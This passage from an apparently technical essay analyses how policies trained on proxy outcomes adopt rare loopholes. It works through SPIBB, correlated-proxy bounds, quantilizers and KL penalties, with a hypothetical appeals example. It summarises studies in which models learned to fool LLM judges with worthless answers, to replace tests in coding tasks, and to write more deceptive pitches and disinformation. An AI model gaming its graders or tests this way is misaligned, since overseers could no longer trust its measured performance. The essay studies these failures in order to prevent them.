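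A release test behaves the same way. Suppose the developer knows the win rate of the baseline, COMMON, and tries a candidate on live appeals. C's win rate is 0.4805 above the baseline's, and B's is 0.0305 above it. By Hoeffding's formula with δ = 0.05, the developer needs about 7 appeals to show that C beats the baseline and about 1,610 to show that B does. C needs fewer because its gap is nearly 16 times as large, and the required number of appeals is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

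A stricter confidence requirement would barely delay C. A yearly risk budget at Cursor's pace requires a δ of about 0.00003, and even then C would need only about 23 appeals. A loophole that greatly raises the measured outcome generally looks like an unusually well-supported improvement.

#### How a rare loophole becomes a common one

A developer can pool the logs from successive rounds to learn more about uncommon actions. If each round adds 10,000 appeals and the policy keeps using C in 0.01% of them, C gains about one example per round. After about 50 rounds, C reaches the threshold, and the next version uses it for every appeal. At Cursor's fastest pace, this would take about ten days if the product handled 10,000 appeals per round.

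Users would have seen almost no sign of the change until then. C's share of appeals would stay at 1 in 10,000 for 50 releases, then jump to 100%. The developer's dashboard would show the win rate doubling from 0.45 to 0.90.

A higher threshold postpones the adoption of C. With a threshold of 1,000, COMMON would keep C at 1% at first but adopt it after about ten rounds of pooled data, while RARE would take about 1,000 rounds. Training only on the latest log would keep C below the threshold in both cases, but it would also discard evidence about useful strategies that the baseline rarely tries.

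SPIBB's theorem holds throughout because it concerns the measured win rate, and C wins 90% of appeals under the conditions that produced the log. Bounding the true value would require a further assumption about how it relates to the measured win rate.

### Does frequency predict which loophole wins?

The closest experimental evidence comes from models that learn to fool an automated judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the starting model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. They call this product, scaled to one training step, the pattern's exposure.

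The starting model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about 0.011%, which is close to C's frequency in RARE. In three control runs that started at such low rates, the model did not learn to exploit any pattern within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues then used fine-tuning to make the patterns more common. In 12 of their main runs, the model learned to exploit at least one pattern, and the first it learned was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs.

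The model received between 234 and 804 rewards for using a pattern before the pattern became established. This resembles SPIBB's threshold, although nobody had set one. It suggests that a developer should check how often the baseline uses a loophole as well as how much reward the loophole earns.

The evidence is narrow. Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns artificially, and the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. In six smaller runs with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, the two patterns came in the same order as in the main runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and a fraudulent one therefore earned a larger relative reward. The experiments also dealt with flaws in a judge rather than social rules.

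Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give a reason not to rely on a low initial rate of cheating. They recorded 325 training runs in which models wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the tests or by writing code to fit the visible examples. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. A model that seldom cheated at first could discover a way to cheat and use it much more often later in the same run.

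Deng and colleagues compared different training runs and found that the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all affected how soon cheating took over. Generating more responses tended to make this happen sooner, because the model was more likely to come across a rare trick and be rewarded for it. These results do not contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, who predicted which of several patterns would dominate within a single run.

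Online training can quickly amplify a rare trick because each success makes the next attempt more likely. SPIBB prevents this while C is below the threshold. The successful appeal in RARE's log does not make C more frequent in the next log, so examples of C accumulate at a steady rate.

An offline phase of cautious training may not protect a model that later trains online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with direct preference optimization at three levels of caution, then trained each version online against a set of imperfect reward models. They measured the damage by adding up, over the online run, how far the predicted reward exceeded accuracy on school mathematics problems. The totals were 31, 43 and 146, and the most cautious version had the highest.

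This is weak evidence that caution increases reward hacking. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. For most of the training, predicted reward was lower than accuracy, the opposite of what reward hacking would produce. Sahoo and colleagues also tied the strength of the online KL penalty to the level of caution, so the versions differed in both phases. The training method was not SPIBB, and the environment had no institutional rules to exploit.

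### Training for sales, votes and attention

Training on a commercial outcome can increase harmful behaviour even without a procedural trick like the deadline. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who chose between the messages, and the model trained on the winner.

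This is a small step by the distance measures used earlier. Choosing the better of two samples can at most double the probability of any message, so in the ideal case no importance weight exceeds 2. The baseline also wrote every message in the training data, which satisfies the support condition.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its starting version in contests before the simulated audience. They used GPT-4o to detect false product claims in the sales pitches and disinformation in the election messages and posts.

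| | Win rate against the starting model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Harm increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation fell in Llama's social media posts but more than doubled in Qwen's, so fine-tuning had changed Qwen more than ideal selection between two samples could.

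The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff in sales look steeper than these figures do because it pairs a 6.3% sales gain from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from another. The first method increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The second also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. False product claims and populist rhetoric increased again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much harm the training causes therefore depends on what the audience rewards. US consumer law already prohibits deceptive selling, so the false product claims are not strictly rule loopholes.

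The commercial gain also appeared outside the simulation. El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with the second method, and participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). If the comparisons were independent, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound would be 52.2%, so the trained model would pass a release test based on customers' preferences. That test would not measure the model's rate of false product claims, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, though a change that small could be noise in the classifier.

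## Guarantees when the outcome is only a proxy

The best-developed assumption is that the measured outcome and the true value are correlated in the baseline's behavior. Other methods assume less about the outcome, but they either limit how much the policy can change or require people to measure the harm directly.

### Correlation under the baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measured outcome that has a positive correlation r with the true value across the situations and actions that the baseline produces. (This r is a single number, unlike the reward r(x, y).) The paper says reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true value below the baseline's. This is a regression with ζ = 0, applied to the true value instead of the outcome.

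The definition deliberately leaves out actions that the baseline never takes. In one of their simulations, a designer rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of all traffic, because faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. A trained car learns to stop forever on a highway on-ramp. The cars behind it never arrive, but traffic on the highway speeds up enough to raise the average. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so speed and journey time are well correlated in ordinary driving.

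Let G̃ be the new policy's gain over the baseline on the proxy and G its gain in true value. Let σ̃ and σ be the standard deviations of the proxy and the true value under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 is

G/σ ≥ (1/r) · ( G̃/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, and the new policy must not do anything that the baseline never does.

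The proof rescales the proxy and the true value so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline. Subtracting r times the true value from the proxy leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true value and has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with divergence χ² from the baseline can raise the remainder's mean to at most √((1 − r²)χ²). If the proxy's mean rises by more than this, the mean true value must rise too.

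The developer can therefore train the policy to maximize the proxy minus σ̃√(1 − r²) · √χ². The bound for the baseline is zero, so a perfect optimizer would never return a policy with a negative bound, but it might fail to improve on the baseline. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy beats the baseline on both measures but no policy has a bound above zero.

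Unlike the guarantees in earlier sections, this theorem has no δ. It assumes that r, both standard deviations, the divergence and the proxy gain are known exactly, so a developer estimating them from a finite log would have to add a margin for the error in each estimate.

### The bound for appeals

In RARE, r is about 0.72. Always using B raises the win rate by 1.49 times its standard deviation, and the divergence is 2.33, so the penalty is 1.05. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.016 in units of true value, a little under half the real gain of 0.035.

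Always using C raises the win rate by 20.7 standard deviations, but the divergence is 9,999 and the penalty is 69. The bound is −1.80, and the policy gets no certificate. (It would in fact lower the true value by 1.41.)

The theorem requires a positive correlation r, so it does not apply to COMMON, where r is about −0.83. Strategies A and B have similar results, so r depends mostly on the 1% of appeals that use C, which have win rates far above average and true values far below it. If C made up about 0.08% of appeals, r would be zero.

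A developer who knew that r was −0.83 could still use the theorem by rewarding losses instead of wins. The correlation would then be +0.83, and the theorem would certify a gain of at least 0.006 from replacing C with A. The real gain is 0.014. But a developer who merely assumed that winning was good could get a false guarantee. In COMMON, any assumed r above 0.42 would certify a policy that always uses C. In RARE, the assumed r would have to exceed 0.978.

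These figures treat a strategy as a single action. In the earlier example of a 500-token letter, where each 50–50 choice becomes 55–45, χ² is 144. With r = 0.72, the proxy would have to rise by 8.3 standard deviations for the guarantee to hold. If the letters' chances of winning had a standard deviation of 0.1, that would be a gain of 83 percentage points, which is impossible from a baseline of 41.5%.

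### Small changes over many steps

Language model developers usually penalize changes in the probability of each action rather than changes in how often each situation arises. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in tasks with many steps, no penalty of the usual kind on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true value.

Their proof uses a policy that can slip from a good situation into a bad one that looks better on the proxy, and cannot return. With γ = 0.99, the baseline has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between the two at each step is only 0.004, yet the bad situation's share of the discounted time spent in either situation rises from half to two thirds. In their diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step likewise leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

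When a chatbot answers one prompt and stops, the two kinds of divergence are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train agents over whole conversations or with tools. Over a whole conversation, a support agent that is slightly more discouraging in each reply could make many more customers give up.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on the traffic problem and four others. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and in the diabetes simulation, the proxy prioritizes the price of insulin. In a grid puzzle, a robot gets credit for watering every tomato whenever it stands in a sprinkler. In the language model experiment, a reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true value.

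The table gives the median true reward of five runs, and higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Grid puzzle | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
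| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as on actions |

Training without a penalty did worse than the baseline in every case. Penalties on actions did not help the diabetes patient and barely changed the pandemic result, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures beat the baseline in all four multi-step problems. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The experiment is much better evidence for using some penalty than for choosing chi-squared.

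The "true" reward in the language model test is also only a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a model on it directly because they found that, with enough optimization, a model could hack it too.

These results would be hard to reproduce from a log. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer cannot observe. The method also generates new episodes from both policies throughout training. It uses them to train a network to distinguish the two policies' behavior, then uses that network to estimate the importance weights. Laidlaw and colleagues leave offline methods for reward hacking to future work.

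### The worst true value consistent with r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true value that has correlation r with the proxy and a given average and spread under the baseline. For each policy they find the least favorable of these, then train the policy to do as well as possible against it. Their theorem, in the same notation, is

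G/σ ≥ r · G̃/σ̃ − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (G̃/σ̃)² ).

This is the exact worst case, so it is never weaker than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. If the policy always uses B in RARE, the guaranteed gain is 0.023 instead of 0.016. If it always uses C, the result is −1.41, which is the actual loss. With three strategies, only two sets of true values fit the known correlation, average and spread, and the real set is the worse of the two for C.

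The sharper bound can certify a larger gain for policies that the earlier bound already certified, but it does not certify any additional policies. For a policy with a positive proxy gain, each bound is above zero exactly when (G̃/σ̃)² > (1 − r²)χ².

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the two training methods in the same five environments. All scores in the table are relative to the baseline, which scores 0.

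| | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Grid puzzle | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Language model | −1.8 | −0.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The new method had a better worst case in every environment but a lower true reward in three of them. All its worst-case scores are negative, so none of the five trained policies has a certificate, even though all of them improved on the baseline in practice. An exact optimizer would have scored at least zero, because it could have returned the baseline. The negative scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the optimization, which again relies on a neural network's estimate of the importance weights.

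The results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four environments other than the language model. Only 13 of the 36 settings produced a policy with a higher true reward than the baseline. At r = 0.1, which should be the most cautious setting, the policies did worse than the baseline in all four environments. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose the r with the best worst-case score, a method that does not require the true reward but does not establish the real correlation.

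A variant narrows the possibilities by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. With this assumption, the worst case rose above zero, to 0.20 in the traffic problem and 0.65 in the pandemic one. When the evaluation used the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from training, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The certificate therefore depends on how complete the list of features is, and in the appeals example the list would have had to include the deadline.

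### What random audits reveal about r

An outcome log is not enough to estimate r, because it contains wins and losses but not true values. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of cases, computing the sample correlation, and, to be cautious, using the lower end of a confidence interval. For appeals, independent reviewers would have to judge a random sample on the merits.

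Suppose reviewers audit 300 of RARE's appeals and judge each strategy correctly. The chance that none of the 300 uses C is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%. In that case, the sample contains only A and B, whose true values equal their win rates, so the estimated correlation is 1. The penalty in both theorems disappears, and they certify that always using C would raise the true value by 0.485, the full increase in the win rate.

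Using a confidence interval for the correlation would not prevent C from being certified. The standard method, Fisher's z-transformation, gives an interval of zero width when the sample correlation is 1. If small errors by the reviewers lowered the estimate to 0.99, the lower end of the 95% interval would still be about 0.987, above the 0.978 needed. The method fails here because it assumes roughly normal data, and data in which one appeal in 10,000 has a disastrous value are far from normal.

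When the sample does include a deadline appeal, the estimate is far too low instead: one such appeal among 300 gives a correlation of about −0.58. So 300 audits of RARE would almost never produce an estimate near the true 0.72. An auditor would need about 30,000 audits, three times the number of appeals in the log, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deadline appeal.

In COMMON, 300 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one use of the loophole. But audits cannot show that a rare loophole would be harmless if the new policy used it all the time.

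### Quantilizers

Some guarantees don't require the proxy to correlate with the true outcome, because they limit how much any action's probability can rise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduced a method with this kind of guarantee, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Taylor's motivating example is a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

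A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by the measured outcome and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. The average of any nonnegative measure of harm can therefore rise at most 1/q-fold, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. With q = 0.1, C rises from 1% to 10% of appeals in COMMON and from 0.01% to 0.1% in RARE.

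The table shows the effect of choosing different values of q, assuming that the developer knows the win rates.

| q | C's share in COMMON | Win rate in COMMON | True value in COMMON | True value in RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 1% | 0.4195 | 0.4005 | 0.4149 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.4390 | 0.4010 | 0.4297 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 0.4650 | 0.4017 | 0.4495 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.4950 | 0.3050 | 0.4486 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.9000 | −1 | 0.4355 |

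In COMMON, lowering q helps slightly until q reaches 0.3, but at 0.29 the true value is already below the baseline's. The win rate keeps rising, so it does not reveal this drop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger in general terms, as a setting that appears to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats the threshold of its quantilizing agent as given and leaves open how an agent could adjust it through experience.

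To choose q, the developer needs an upper limit on the baseline's average hidden cost, c. In the appeals example the hidden cost of an appeal is its win rate minus its true value, which is 1.9 for C and zero for A and B. The gain in true value is at least

G̃ − (1/q − 1)c.

Audits work better here than they did for estimating r. If reviewers find no hidden cost in 400 random appeals, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.75% of the baseline's appeals have one. If no appeal can have a hidden cost above 1.9, c is at most 0.0142. With q = 0.3 in RARE, the win rate rises by 0.035 and the hidden cost by at most 0.033, so the developer can certify an improvement of 0.002, although the real gain is 0.035. A clean sample leads the correlation method to approve C for every appeal, but here any hidden cost that the reviewers may have missed can increase only threefold.

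The developer still has to justify the cap of 1.9 and the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. If some appeals had large hidden benefits, these could cancel the hidden costs of other appeals in the baseline's average. A new policy might then keep the appeals with hidden costs and drop those with hidden benefits.

Quantilizers also give up improvements that depend on rare actions. An honest strategy that won 90% of appeals but appeared only once in 10,000 would rise to only one in 3,000 at q = 0.3. The limit also gives little protection unless the baseline stays fixed. If each release became the baseline for the next, C would go from 0.01% to 100% of RARE's appeals in eight releases, which would take about 40 hours at Cursor's fastest pace. Similarly, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer building another agent has no special reason to make it a quantilizer. The paper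 also leaves open where a trusted baseline would come from.

### Limiting changes in both directions

A quantilizer can drop any of the baseline's strategies entirely. A stricter method also limits how much each strategy's probability can fall. For example, if every probability must stay within 10% of its old value, strategy A can fall from 70% to no less than 63%. If the strategies' true values all lie between −1 and 1, the policy's average true value can then fall by at most 0.1.

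Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke applied a related idea to search rankings in 2024. Their method removes the incentive to move a learned ranking far from a trusted one. This limits how much performance can fall, and the limit holds without any assumption about how users click.

Such a limit does not require measuring the true value, but it greatly restricts improvement. In RARE, the 10% rule allows B to rise from 29.99% to about 33%, which raises the win rate by 0.0015. Always using B would raise it by 0.035, so the developer gives up about 96% of the available gain. In return, C can rise only from 0.01% to 0.011%. The rule suits an outcome that the developer hardly trusts, as long as the baseline is acceptable.

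### Measuring the side effects

If people can measure the harm, the developer can make it a separate outcome with its own minimum acceptable level. Satija and others extended SPIBB this way in 2021. The user decides how to weigh the outcomes against each other, and the new policy must, with high probability, do at least as well as the baseline on each one. They tested the method on a grid puzzle and on hospital data on sepsis treatment.

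If the appeals developer records whether each appeal exploited the deadline and does not allow the share that did to rise, the best policy in COMMON uses B in 99% of appeals and C in 1%. Its win rate is 0.4545 and its true value is 0.4355, compared with 0.4195 and 0.4005 for the baseline. Without this second outcome, SPIBB would use C for every appeal.

Somebody must have thought of the deadline in advance, as with a shield against unsafe actions. Laidlaw and colleagues make this objection to constraints in general, because using them replaces the problem of specifying the right reward with that of specifying the right constraints.

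Audits can avoid this problem if SPIBB's threshold counts only the appeals that a reviewer has judged on the merits. The developer can still use the full log to estimate win rates. In 400 audits of COMMON, reviewers would see only about four deadline appeals, so C would stay at 1% under a threshold of 50. C would reach the threshold after about 5,000 audits, and by then the reviewers would have seen 50 examples of the harm. Nobody would have to name the loophole beforehand, but the reviewers would have to recognize the harm when they saw it. The drawback is that a useful new strategy would also have to wait for 50 reviews.

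### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

KL penalties barely reduced the number of loopholes that models found in simulated institutions. Two theoretical papers explain how a policy can have a small KL divergence from its baseline and still behave very differently where it matters.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study outcomes that are the sum of the true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can raise the average outcome by any amount with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value.

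For example, suppose the chance of an outcome above t is 1/t³ under the baseline. A new policy produces such outcomes with probability 1/t, which raises the average by more than 1. The KL divergence falls from 0.013 at t = 1,000 to only 0.00003 at t = 1 million. The chi-squared divergence rises from about 1,000 to about 1 million, so a limit on the chi-squared divergence would rule these policies out.

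When errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps the average outcome close to the baseline's. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can increase the true value indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues think errors are probably not independent of true value in practice, but they found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best ones were very improbable. Producing one in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.026.

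A win-or-loss outcome cannot cause this particular failure because it is bounded. Revenue per conversation might cause it if a few enormous orders came from mistakes or deception. The developer could count revenue only up to a fixed amount, but this would ignore genuine differences among the largest sales. Even when the outcome is bounded, a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. Raising C from 0.01% to 1% of RARE's appeals requires a KL divergence of only 0.036 and lowers the true value by 0.014.

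*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a baseline that has learned to imitate trusted people. Suppose the staff who wrote the original appeals never exploited the deadline, but the imitator gives that strategy a probability of 0.01% because it cannot rule it out. A new model with the same probabilities as the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the staff. So keeping a new model close to the imitator does not ensure that it stays close to the staff.

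Their main theorem concerns new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable rule that the people it imitates might be following and gives shorter rules more weight. One such rule is to behave normally until some new event happens and then maximize the reward. Past data can't count against this rule, because it predicts the same behavior as the ordinary rule until the event. If it takes Δ more bits to describe than the ordinary rule, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times the ordinary rule's. A policy that follows it after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits over its whole remaining lifetime.

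The bound does not depend on how well the trusted people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards the publicly available Mixtral-8x7B. The base model rarely gives simple behavior a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the results bad but not catastrophic.

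SPIBB avoids part of this problem because it copies the baseline exactly in situations missing from the log, whereas a KL limit lets the policy concentrate all of its permitted divergence in one of them. But if the baseline is itself an imitator, SPIBB also copies its errors.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The policy could then do only what the person might plausibly do, instead of anything the imitator cannot rule out. In theory this restores the protection, but people would have to answer the questions, and the system would have to wait for them in unfamiliar situations, where a quick answer might be most valuable. The ideal version requires too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to test it.
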